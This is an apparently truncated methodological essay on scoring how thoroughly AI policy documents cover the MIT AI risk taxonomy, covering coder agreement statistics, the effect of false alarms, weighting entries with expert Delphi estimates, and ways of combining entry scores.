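In the pilot, governance failure was the most covered risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an earlier page of the project, set this result aside because the model's understanding of the category was "not correct enough". The current rubric guards against this mistake by counting a description of ordinary governance structures only if the document explains how those structures might fail.

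That's the right rule, but governance failure is still near the top of the list, and the Initiative still warns about the bias. American policymakers may write a lot about failing oversight. Someone could check in a few days by reading 50 of the ticked documents.

### No credit for duties that don't name the risk

The model credits a document only if it addresses "the risk itself". This rule keeps the model from giving too much credit, but it can also make it give too little, because a duty that would reduce a risk without naming it doesn't count.

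Suppose a benefits agency requires caseworkers to read the whole file before they accept a software recommendation to refuse a claim. The rule directly reduces overreliance on AI. But if the rule never mentions overreliance, a strict coder gives it a 1 on that entry, while giving a 2 to a discussion paper that describes overreliance as a concern in two sentences and proposes nothing.

The result is even stranger for governance failure. A report complaining that a regulator has no staff counts as addressing this risk. A law that gives the regulator clear powers and enough staff makes the failure less likely, but it doesn't count unless it also describes how regulators fail.

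Laws often state duties without giving the reasons for them. Of the 13 documents that Saeri and colleagues studied, seven explicitly linked their measures to risks, two did so implicitly and four did not. One of the four was Senate Bill 1047, a California bill on the most capable AI models. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

Coders could instead give credit for what a provision does. Prabhakar and colleagues take this approach when they say that a portfolio can govern AI agents through general duties on oversight and cybersecurity, even if it never uses the word "agent". AGORA's annotators, who tag documents by theme, take an approach between the two. The Emerging Technology Observatory tells them to go by what the text states or "clearly and directly implies", and to consider only the parts that have practical effect.

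Coders will disagree more when judging by function, because almost any duty might reduce some risk, and one coder will see a connection where another doesn't. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) gives an idea of how much harder this is. People marked up five policy texts for the paper, and on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule and 0.64 on which hazard the rule addressed.

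I would therefore have coders fill in two columns. The first records whether the document names the risk. The second records whether it contains a duty that would reduce the risk, and the coder must explain how in one sentence. Documents with a tick only in the first column mostly discuss the risk without requiring anyone to reduce it. The current rubric misses documents with a tick only in the second.

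### Would another coder agree?

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two coders gave the same answer. It can be misleading when a risk is rare. If a risk appears in 2% of documents, a coder who never ticks it will agree with a perfect coder 98% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement in the same way as the modified kappa for expert panels:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

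In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), people and a committee of three language models checked 30 runs of AI agents for policy violations. They agreed on 24 runs, or 80%. The people found five violations, and the committee found one of them. Since there were six disagreements, the committee must also have flagged two runs that the people considered clean.

The people said "violation" in 5 of 30 runs and the committee in 3. If both had chosen verdicts at random at those rates, they would have agreed on a violation 1.7% of the time (5/30 × 3/30) and on a clean run 75% of the time (25/30 × 27/30), for a chance agreement of 76.7%. Observed agreement was 80%, so kappa is (0.800 − 0.767) ÷ (1 − 0.767), or 0.14.

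*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study in which most of the coded incidents fell into one category, had kappas between 0.32 and 0.47. It warns that kappa understates agreement in such cases and recommends reading it together with the raw agreement rate. That is good advice, but the low kappa for the 30 runs also reflected a real problem, because the committee missed four violations out of five. In a coverage study, the rare entries are usually the ones that people report as gaps, so it's worth publishing how many of the human ticks the model found for each entry.

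**Weighted kappa** is for ordered scales, where confusing "none" with "good" is a worse mistake than confusing "none" with "minimal". In this invented example, two coders scored 100 documents on one entry.

| | Coder B: none | Coder B: minimal | Coder B: good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: none** | 70 | 8 | 0 |
| **Coder A: minimal** | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| **Coder A: good** | 0 | 2 | 2 |

They agree on 82 documents, and ordinary kappa is 0.51. For weighted kappa, we add up the disagreements, count the bigger ones more heavily, and compare the total with what chance would produce:

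**weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ chance disagreement)**

A disagreement of one level counts as 1 with both *linear* and *quadratic* weights, while a disagreement of two levels counts as 2 with linear weights and 4 with quadratic weights. All 18 disagreements in the table are one level apart, so the observed total is 18 either way. Two coders with the same habits who scored at random would produce, on average, a total of 43.1 with linear weights and 55.4 with quadratic weights. Weighted kappa is therefore 0.58 with linear weights and 0.68 with quadratic weights.

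On a common scale, agreement from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The same 100 pairs of scores can fall in either range depending on the weights, so Prabhakar and colleagues require researchers to state which weights they use.

Weighting can also hide the disagreements that matter most for coverage. The coders split between "none" and "minimal" on 14 documents. Quadratic weights treat these splits as small errors, but if a mention is enough for a tick, each one determines whether a document gets a tick. If only "good" counts, each coder credits four documents and would report a breadth of 4%, but only two documents are on both coders' lists. A study should recalculate agreement at the threshold it uses for the score.

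**Krippendorff's alpha** also measures agreement between coders. It works for any number of them, even if some skipped some documents. It compares how often coders differ with how often two scores would differ if we drew them at random from everybody's scores combined. Eight of the 60 verdicts on the 30 agent runs are "violation", so two verdicts drawn at random would differ 23.5% of the time. The people and the committee differed on 20% of the runs, so alpha is 1 − (20 ÷ 23.5), or 0.15, almost the same as kappa. Like kappa, alpha has versions for ordered scales.

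A common rule is to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is at least 0.667 but below 0.80, and firm ones when it is 0.80 or higher. *AURA-Eval* (2026), in which three people labelled the behaviour of AI agents, reported an alpha of 0.742 and interpreted it by this rule. The thresholds are conventions, and alpha can exceed them for all 24 entries together but be much lower for a single entry.

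### Agreement on the MIT entries

The closest thing to a reliability test for the MIT entries used news reports rather than policies. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently classified ten AI incidents, and eight language models then did the same. One task was to pick the most suitable of the 24 entries.

The experts often disagreed with each other. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.31 for the severity of the harm and 0.56 for the incident's risk level under the EU AI Act. On risk level, four of the eight models agreed with the experts' final answers less than chance would predict. After the team clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the experts on every task.

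This is encouraging, but the team tested the improved instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them. It plans to test future versions on incidents it has set aside. With ten incidents, one changed answer also moves the agreement rate by ten percentage points. Under the original instructions, the models that did worse than the experts at choosing among the 24 entries were behind by about one incident, which could easily be luck.

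Choosing one entry for a short news report is also easier than making 24 separate decisions about a long law, so I expect agreement on policies to be lower. We won't know by how much until the validation study appears.

The models also differed in consistency. When they classified the same incident three times, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. Consistency is necessary, but a consistent model can still be wrong. A colleague may notice if a human coder misunderstands "governance failure", but if one model codes the whole archive, the same mistake affects all 1,000 documents.

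*Executable Governance for AI* describes two precautions that coverage studies could copy. Its annotators first worked through 30 practice items, and the researchers rewrote the instructions wherever the annotators disagreed. Later, one item in 20 was a hidden test with a known answer, which showed whether the annotators' standards were drifting.

### What a 90% accurate coder reports

Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents address a risk, and the coder is right 90% of the time whether or not a document addresses it. The coder correctly ticks 90 of the 100 and wrongly ticks 10% of the other 900, which is another 90. The study reports 180 documents, or 18%, when the true share is 10%, and half of the ticks are wrong.

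In general,

**reported share = (true share × hit rate) + ((1 − true share) × false-alarm rate)**

The same coder would report that 10.8% of documents address a risk when only 1% do, and 82% when 90% do. Errors like these make rare risks look more common than they are and common risks look rarer, so the measured differences in attention are smaller than the real ones.

But a coder's accuracy varies from entry to entry. The model found AI welfare in none of the 684 federal documents and multi-agent risks in 1.3% of them, so its false-alarm rate for those two entries must be well below 10%. The rate could be much higher for governance failure. If two risks each appear in 10% of documents and the coder finds 90% of the true cases of both, false-alarm rates of 2% and 30% would produce reported shares of 11% and 36%. A chart would then show one risk getting more than three times as much attention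 as the other, only because the coder's false-alarm rates differ.

False alarms distort a portfolio's score even more, because a single tick is enough for credit. If 20 documents all ignore a risk and the coder has a 10% chance of wrongly ticking each one, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that the portfolio gets credit for covering it. Before reporting that a portfolio covers an entry, a researcher should read the passage behind the tick, especially if it is the only one.

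If we know the error rates, we can turn the formula round and recover the true share:

**true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)**

For the first example, that is (0.18 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%. The error rates have to come from documents that people have coded by hand, and a small sample isn't enough. If a researcher checks 50 documents that don't address the risk and the model has wrongly marked five as addressing it, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anything from about 3% to 22%, and the corrected share could be anything from zero to 17%.

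Reading the documents that the model has ticked is usually more efficient. In this example there are 180, and a careful reader would find that 90 don't belong. The other ten true cases are among the 820 unticked documents, so the reader would also check a random sample of those to estimate how many the model missed.

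## Weight the entries by importance

Even if the coders get every tick right, the score still depends on how much each tick counts. The basic coverage score, though called unweighted, gives each of the MIT taxonomy's 24 entries an equal weight of 1/24, or 4.2%. A subject's share of the score therefore depends on how many entries the designers gave it, which is why AI system safety makes up 25% and privacy and security only 8%.

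Other weights need only a small change to the formula:

**weighted coverage score = weights of the addressed entries, added up ÷ all the weights, added up**

The difficulty is finding weights that someone can defend.

### What 272 experts estimated

The obvious source of weights is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, because its experts rated these same 24 entries. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 panel members, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed every round.

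For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The levels covered ten kinds of harm.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
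| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland.

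They answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they are doing and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

A risk's mean severity is the average of the severity levels, numbered from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), weighted by the share of points on each level. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with 20% on negligible, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic. Its mean severity is (0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5), or 2.55.

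These are the five risks with the highest means under business as usual. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% [16.9–26.4] | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% [12.0–21.6] | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% [15.1–27.5] | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% [12.1–24.8] | 11% |
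| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% [8.9–18.1] | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. With mitigations, every risk stayed at 5% or higher, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, environmental harm (12%), inequality and worse jobs (11%), and concentration of power.

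Mitigation lowered the mean severity of every risk by a similar amount, between 0.36 and 0.53 points, with a median of 0.44.

### One panel, several sets of weights

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tie on mean severity, so a score that uses the means as weights treats them as equally important. But the panel thought dangerous capabilities more likely to end in catastrophe, by 21.5% to 16.6%. If we use those chances as weights, dangerous capabilities counts for about 30% more. (The two confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so even the order is uncertain.)

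The tie is possible because the mean treats every step on the scale as equal, while the harms grow much larger from one level to the next. For example, a hypothetical risk that is certain to cause a substantial loss of $10 million has a mean severity of 3. A second risk has a 60% chance of causing the same loss and a 10% chance of each of the other four levels, so its mean is also 3. If a catastrophe costs $1 trillion, the second risk has an expected loss of about $100 billion, 10,000 times that of the first.

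Almost all the expected harm, measured in dollars, comes from the top level, so the weights end up nearly proportional to the chances of catastrophe. That assumes catastrophes are all about the same size, which we can't check with the rubric because it puts two million deaths and human extinction on the same level.

The panel also picked the three risks that concerned them most. Cyberattacks and weapons came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by concentration of power at 23.5%. Competitive dynamics, which shares first place on mean severity, didn't make the top five. Overreliance came eighth here but 20th by severity. One possible reason for the differences is that all the experts chose from all 24 risks, but rated severity only for risks in their own areas of expertise.

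There are three main candidates for the weights, and each requires us to assume something different.

| Weight | How to calculate it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average level on the 1–5 scale | Each step up the scale matters equally |
| Expected harm | Chance of each level × size of the harm, added up | Deaths, money and rights fit into one unit, and the estimates for rare disasters are sound |
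| Possible reduction | Business as usual minus mitigated | The experts had similar measures in mind, and policy can deliver them |

The choice can decide which policy looks better. Suppose a taxonomy contained only the first four risks in the panel's table, and we compared a policy that addresses competitive dynamics with one that addresses concentration of power.

| Weights | Policy on competitive dynamics | Policy on concentration of power |
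|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Mean severity | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 21.5% | 23.3% |
| Reduction in that chance | 27.8% | 19.4% |

The last row uses reductions of 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics, 9 for cyberattacks and weapons, and 7 for concentration of power. The experts thought mitigation could do a lot about competitive dynamics and rather less about concentration of power.

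MIT FutureTech's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, lets users switch between these measures. Its description says the bars are ranked by how much mitigation lowers mean severity, but by default they are sorted by the percentage for catastrophe, highest first. A reader could easily quote one ranking thinking it was the other.

### Which weight fits a claim about adequacy

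Severity is a reasonable weight to use when arguing that a government's attention doesn't match what experts worry about. That argument requires only a measure of worry, and mean severity is less sensitive than expected harm to the chances of catastrophe, which the experts disagreed about most.

The third weight is in principle the best of the three for measuring adequacy, because an omission makes a policy less adequate only to the extent that a measure would have reduced the risk. Suppose one law ignores a severe danger that no known measure would reduce, and another ignores a moderate danger that an inexpensive rule would halve. Severity weights penalise the first law more, even though addressing the danger would not have reduced it.

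A good objection to using the panel's "pragmatic" scenario for every purpose is that a government should consider expensive remedies for a terrible danger when there is no cheap one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests restricting deployment or pausing frontier development in such cases. An advocate of a ban should ask experts how much it would reduce each risk, and weight the entries by their answers.

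The panel's business-as-usual baseline includes the laws already in force. If a fraud law works well, the remaining risk of fraud is low, further measures can't reduce it much, and fraud gets a small weight. So the better the law works, the less credit it gets for addressing fraud. Weights based on the difference between the panel's two scenarios therefore suit proposed laws better than existing ones. Scoring an existing law would require an estimate of the risk without it, which the panel didn't make.

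The reductions also apply to a whole package of measures. Slowing the race between developers would presumably reduce the risk from dangerous capabilities too, so some of that risk's 10-point reduction may come from a rule that a coder would count under competitive dynamics. The researchers kept the description of the package short to avoid steering the experts, and accept that different experts probably imagined different policies. They also point out that a risk with a higher starting level has more room to fall, so a large reduction may be a poor guide to how well the measures work.

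The remaining risk can be unacceptable even after a large reduction. Cyberattacks and weapons had one of the biggest reductions, and the panel still put the chance of catastrophe from them at 12%. A policy that did everything in the pragmatic scenario could score 100% on these weights and still be inadequate by most people's standards, so the remaining risk should appear next to the score.

The choice may matter less in practice than this suggests. The falls in mean severity run from 0.36 to 0.53, so the largest weight would be only about one and a half times the smallest. An instrument that addresses 8 of the 24 entries scores 33% with equal weights. It would score 42% if those eight had the largest weight and the other 16 had the smallest, and 25% if the weights were reversed. These are the limits for any instrument that addresses eight entries, and most scores would change much less. Weights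 based on expected harm can be far more unequal and can change a score almost without limit.

### When the weight belongs to a cause

The taxonomy mixes causes with outcomes, and the panel's written comments show that this affected the ratings. One expert rated lack of transparency low in severity because the harm it causes appears under other risks. Another blamed opaque systems for deaths in healthcare and aviation. A third described multi-agent risks as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate danger.

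These experts may agree about how dangerous AI is and disagree only about where to record the harm. Suppose a race to build AI produces a model that is then used in a cyberattack. If every expert counts the harm under the race, the model's capabilities and the attack itself, the weights include it three times. If every expert counts it only under the attack, a law that slows the race gets little credit for preventing the harm.

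The chances of catastrophe for the five risks in the panel's table add up to 89.9%. Another 13 risks have at least a 10% chance each, and the remaining six have at least 5% each, so the total for all 24 is roughly 250% or more, which gives a sense of how much they could overlap. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining the chances because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. But a weighted coverage score has to add them up, because it divides by the sum of all the weights. Anyone who uses these chances as weights should first merge the entries that share a catastrophe, or ask experts to assign each harm to only one entry.

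### Three ways to ask for weights

The Delphi experts estimated harm, and turning their estimates into weights takes an extra step. A researcher can also ask people for weights directly.

In **direct rating**, people score the importance of each entry, say from 0 to 10, and the researcher divides each score by the total. The method is quick and easy to understand, but the question "how important is this risk?" is vague. Most people will give weapons a 10 whether the policy could prevent an attack or only inform the public about the risk.

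**Swing weighting** makes the question more specific. The researcher describes a country whose policy does nothing about any of the risks, then how far a good policy could reduce each one. People give 100 points to the improvement they want most and rate the others against it, so one they consider half as valuable gets 50.

Suppose a small country wants to weight four risks. A good law there could prevent a lot of fraud but would have little effect on weapons, because other countries develop them.

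| Risk | Direct rating | Weight | Swing points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 10 | 33% | 50 | 20% |
| Unfair discrimination | 8 | 27% | 70 | 28% |
| Fraud | 7 | 23% | 100 | 40% |
| Environmental harm | 5 | 17% | 30 | 12% |

With direct ratings, a law on weapons and environmental harm and a law on fraud and discrimination each score 50%. With swing weights, the first scores 32% and the second 68%. Swing weights also suit a claim about adequacy better, because they are based on judgments of possible reductions in risk.

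Swing weighting still depends on people noticing the size of the improvement. In theory, an item needs a larger weight if the gap between its best and worst outcomes is larger. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* tested this by varying the gap, and people adjusted their weights too little. Their adjustments fell further short when they stated the weights as ratios than when the researchers derived them by regression. Researchers who use swing weighting could check for this by telling half the panel that a law would prevent twice as much fraud as the other half is told. If both halves give fraud the same weight, the panel is doing direct rating, which ignores the size of the improvement.

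In **pairwise comparison**, respondents see two entries at a time and say which matters more, and by how much. This exposes contradictions. Someone who says that weapons matter three times as much as fraud, and fraud twice as much as privacy, should say that weapons matter six times as much as privacy. If they say twice as much, the researcher can ask them to reconsider.

The disadvantage is that going through all 276 pairs of entries would take over an hour, at 15 seconds each. Comparing the seven domains first, and then only the entries within each domain, cuts the number of pairs to 60. But this shortcut makes the weights depend more on how the taxonomy groups its entries.

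### Weights that follow the shape of the list

People give a subject more weight when a list describes it in more detail. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight the items in several versions of a list that described the same three objectives with three, four, five or six items. The more detailed objectives received significantly higher weights. This splitting bias appeared with several weighting methods, and Weber and colleagues suggest that details make an objective easier to notice and bring to mind.

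So if the MIT team had split weapons into five entries, a panel would probably have given the five more total weight than it gives the single entry now. The unweighted count has the same fault, which many people would hope to fix by adding weights.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes as an explanation that people start by dividing the weight equally within each group of items, then adjust too little towards what they really think. If experts weight all 24 entries in the taxonomy in one list, each entry starts at 4.2%. If they weight the seven domains first, each domain starts at 14.3%. The privacy entry shares its domain with one other and starts at 7.1%, while dangerous capabilities shares its domain with five others and starts at 2.4%. An expert who doesn't think privacy is three times as important as dangerous capabilities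 would have to correct for that starting point, and the experiments suggest that the correction would be too small.

The Delphi experts didn't divide a fixed total among the 24 risks, which protects their ratings from the simplest form of this bias. But turning the ratings into weights brings the bias back, because the severity scale starts at 1 and even a harmless entry gets a weight of 1. Five such entries have a combined weight of 5, more than the 3.49 for cyberattacks and weapons. Subtracting 1 from every mean would reduce the weight of harmless entries to zero, but splitting an entry into several severe ones would still inflate its weight.

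The experts also worked from a list when they divided 100 points among the five levels of harm. Fox and Clemen (2005) showed in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for each event listed in the question, and they think this is because people start from equal shares and adjust too little. With five levels, equal shares would give every risk a 20% chance of catastrophe and a mean severity of 3.

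Suppose an expert believes that a risk has a 5% chance of catastrophe, but 30% of the expert's answer comes from an equal split across the five levels. The expert reports (0.3 × 20%) + (0.7 × 5%), or 9.5%. If the researchers had split the top level in two, one for over a million deaths and one for over 100 million, two of the six levels would be catastrophic. The same expert would then report (0.3 × 33.3%) + (0.7 × 5%), or 13.5%. The risk would cross the 10% line without any change in what the expert believes.

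Nobody knows how strongly this affected the real panel. Its median scores cluster around "substantial", the middle level, which could result from equal shares or from the panel expecting substantial harm. The effect may be weaker among specialists, since Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that groupings had less influence on people with more relevant experience, although their experiments were about choices such as how to share out money. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a later replication of related work, supports the general finding but reports that the effect depends on context more than expected.

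Researchers can test for both biases by giving half of a panel a different version of the list. They can also use a method that is less prone to them. Weber and colleagues found somewhat less splitting bias when people judged whole options and the researchers derived the weights from those judgements. For coverage, researchers would show experts invented policies that each address a different set of risks, ask them to rate each policy, and use regression to estimate how much each entry added to the ratings. Estimating 24 weights would take many invented policies, so it makes sense to do this only for the entries the comparison depends on.

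### How far to trust the panel's numbers

The research group behind the Delphi study also built the taxonomy. The ratings may still be right, but the panel could not reject the list. A risk that the taxonomy leaves out gets a weight of zero, however much it worries the experts. The supplement to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* justifies choosing the taxonomy partly on the grounds that its designers intended the categories to be mutually exclusive, but the categories for dangerous capabilities and weapons overlap.

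The 10% line is also fragile. The researchers call it a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the descriptions of the harm levels could move individual risks across it. They made such a change themselves after six experts tested the first draft of the scale. They raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Those risks would have been almost certain to count as catastrophes under the original threshold. The new threshold leaves a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", where a loss of $50 billion would fall.

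The weights for different risks also come from different sets of experts, ranging from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People who specialise in a risk may worry about it more than others do, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. The researchers invited 826 experts by email or through a colleague's nomination, and 163 of them completed the survey. The researchers also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. If the specialists on every risk exaggerated by the same factor, weights based on the chance of catastrophe wouldn't change, because only the ratios matter. The weights would change if, say, weapons specialists exaggerated more than privacy specialists.

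AI welfare didn't fit the scale because none of the ten kinds of harm happens to an AI system. The researchers told the experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights instead. Many found this hard, and the researchers left AI welfare out of their charts and asked readers not to treat its low ratings as a measure of its importance. One expert thought the risk was almost certainly nothing, but saw a tiny chance of suffering far worse than all factory farming in history. That view produces a weight close to the minimum on the 1–5 scale, even though the expected harm could exceed that of the other 23 entries combined. Until someone designs a scale that includes AI systems, it's better to leave this entry out of a weighted score and report separately whether a policy addresses it.

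### Whose values should set the weights?

A severity scale contains judgements about value as well as estimates of fact. On this scale, the "catastrophic" level starts at $100 billion in losses or one million deaths, which values a life at $100,000. The thresholds for the "severe" level value it at about $1 million. American regulators typically use more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The researchers acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equivalent, and that an authoritarian regime nobody could remove might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

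The argument for leaving the weights to experts is that most people have never heard of some of these risks. Someone who weights "multi-agent risks" after reading one sentence will probably respond to the name or to recent news. The structure of a list may also bias people more when they have less experience of the subject.

But expertise in AI doesn't qualify anyone to judge how many privacy violations are as bad as a death. Suppose a rule against weapons would prevent 50 deaths and a rule against surveillance would keep 2 million people out of a police database. Experts are the right people to estimate those numbers. The surveillance rule does more good if keeping 40,000 people out of the database is worth more than saving one life, and a security researcher has no special authority on that question.

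The people most exposed to the harm also had little say in the Delphi study. Its experts judged AI users and the affected public to be the most vulnerable groups, but panel members needed at least two years of relevant work or three research contributions. Being rejected for a job by an algorithm wouldn't have qualified someone to join. Among the panel members whose region is known, 79% were from North America or Europe, three people were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa.

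The average from a public survey can hide the views of the people with most at stake. If 5% of a population faces discrimination by automated systems and gives that risk a weight of 30%, while everyone else gives it 2%, the average is 3.4%, which is less than the 4.2% it gets in the unweighted count. Researchers should therefore report separately the weights that affected groups give.

It would be sensible for experts to estimate how much harm a policy could prevent, and for the people who will live under it to decide how the different kinds of harm compare. The two jobs aren't fully separate, because someone has to choose which harms to estimate. The Delphi scale, for example, had a column for property damage but none for loneliness, an omission that matters a good deal for the entry on overreliance. The public panel should therefore see the list of harms before the experts start work, and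 be able to add to it.

Some comparisons don't need specific weights. If one policy addresses every entry that another does and at least one more, it scores higher with any positive weights. Otherwise, the order depends only on the entries that the two policies don't share. If only the first policy addresses weapons and only the second addresses fraud and discrimination, the researcher can ask both groups whether weapons matter more than the other two together, which is much easier to answer than a request for 24 numbers.

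## Combine the scores and compare them with need

The score depends on how a researcher combines the entries, however carefully they are weighted. Almost everyone adds them up, so a policy that omits one risk can make up for it by covering another well.

In Franklin's matrix, which scores each of 29 risks from 0 to 3, two very different instruments can have the same average. An instrument that backs its rules on six risks with audits or fines, and never mentions the other 23, scores 3 on each of the six and averages 18 ÷ 29, or 0.62. An instrument that names 18 risks in its preamble but requires nothing gets the same average, because it scores 1 on each of the 18.

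### Three policies and three ways to combine them

Suppose coders grade three invented policies on three risks, from 0 for silence to 1 for detailed, enforced rules.

| | Fraud | Discrimination | Weapons | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | **0.70** | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Policy B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.63 | **0.60** | 0.4 |
| Policy C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.5** |

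The *arithmetic mean* adds the three scores and divides by three. The *geometric mean* multiplies them and takes the cube root (or the 24th root, for 24 entries). The last column is based only on a policy's weakest entry. Each policy comes first under one of the rules.

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats this as a question of *compensability*. Under an arithmetic mean, a point gained on fraud always makes up for a point lost on weapons. A geometric mean still allows some compensation, but the lower a score falls, the larger the gain needed elsewhere to make up for it. If Policy A's weapons score rose from 0.1 to 0.2, its arithmetic mean would rise by 0.03 and its geometric mean by 0.12, so a government trying to climb a ranking based on geometric means would work on its weakest subject first.

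With a required minimum, a high score on one risk can't make up for a score below the minimum on another. If every policy must score at least 0.4 on each risk, B and C pass and A fails, however good its fraud rules are. Someone has to justify choosing 0.4, though, and a pass or fail doesn't show how much better one passing policy is than another.

Real rankings can change in the same way. The handbook gives the scores of Finland and Japan on the eight parts of a technology index. Finland has the higher arithmetic mean, 74 to 70, despite scoring only 19 for patents against Japan's 100. It also has the higher geometric mean, 67 to 59. But Japan ranks higher if the two are compared by their lowest scores, 21 to 19.

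A drawback of the geometric mean for coverage studies is that a single zero makes the whole score zero. If coders only mark whether each entry is addressed, a law that addresses 23 of the 24 entries in the MIT taxonomy gets the same score as a law that addresses none. Researchers usually avoid this by replacing zero with a small number, but the result then depends on which number they choose. If Policy A did not address weapons, its geometric mean would be 0.46 with zero replaced by 0.1, and 0.22 with zero replaced by 0.01.

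The right way to combine entry scores depends on what they measure. If they measured harm prevented, in a single unit, adding them would be correct, because a policy that prevents 50 deaths from one cause and 10 from another prevents 60. But coverage scores measure what a policy's text contains, and nobody has shown that a detailed fraud rule prevents as much harm as a missing weapons rule allows. Using the lowest entry score as the overall score makes sense if there are certain dangers a policy mustn't ignore. It works badly when the entries are steps leading to the same harm, since a rule that reliably stops companies from releasing untested models makes a gap at a later step less serious.

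Weights don't solve this. People usually assign weights to reflect importance, but the OECD points out that in both kinds of mean they work as rates of exchange. With weights of 40% for fraud and 20% for weapons, a government can make up for losing a full point on weapons by gaining half a point on fraud. An expert who said that fraud was "twice as important" may never have agreed to that trade.

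The handbook recommends *non-compensatory* methods for people who reject such trades. In their basic form, these methods use only which policy does better on each entry, not by how much. This prevents a single very high score from deciding the ranking, but a policy can still rank well with a very low score on one entry. In the table, A beats both B and C on fraud and on discrimination, so with equal weights it comes first even though it barely covers weapons. A required minimum is better for anyone worried about that gap.

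### The entries make up the score

A depression questionnaire adds up answers about sleep, mood and appetite because one condition affects all three. The answers therefore tend to rise and fall together, and psychometricians call such items *reflective*. *Formative* items instead combine to make up the thing being measured. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* gives the example of measuring stress by asking about events such as divorce, losing a job or a death in the family. These events add to a person's stress, but there is no reason for them to happen together.

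The entries in a coverage score are formative, meaning that they jointly define the score and need not be correlated. A government that limits data centers' water use, for example, has no particular reason to regulate voice cloning as well.

Researchers often support a new scale by reporting its *internal consistency*, which is how strongly its items correlate with one another, usually measured by Cronbach's alpha. The expert panel behind the COSMIN checklist agreed that such a statistic can be interpreted only when the items are reflective and all measure the same thing.

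A high alpha for coverage may only reflect differences in document length. In the earlier example, every page has a 2% chance of mentioning any given risk. If half the documents have 10 pages and half have 100, alpha for the 24 entries is about 0.96, well above the 0.70 that many researchers accept. A set of excellent specialised laws, each devoted to one risk, would have a very low alpha.

Dropping an entry from a taxonomy also changes what it measures. A depression questionnaire with 19 questions instead of 20 still measures depression, a little less precisely, but a taxonomy without weapons no longer measures the coverage of weapons. *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators* (Franke, Preacher and Rigdon, 2008) quotes Bollen and Lennox's 1991 warning that "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct." A researcher who deleted the entries in the MIT taxonomy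 that correlate poorly with the rest would probably start with the rarest ones, such as multi-agent risks.

*Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) suggests instead checking, among other things, whether the indicators cover the subject, whether each is relevant, how they relate to outside variables and how much the result changes when one indicator is left out.

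Kruasom also separates two kinds of formative model that are easy to confuse:

**composite = weights × indicators, added up**

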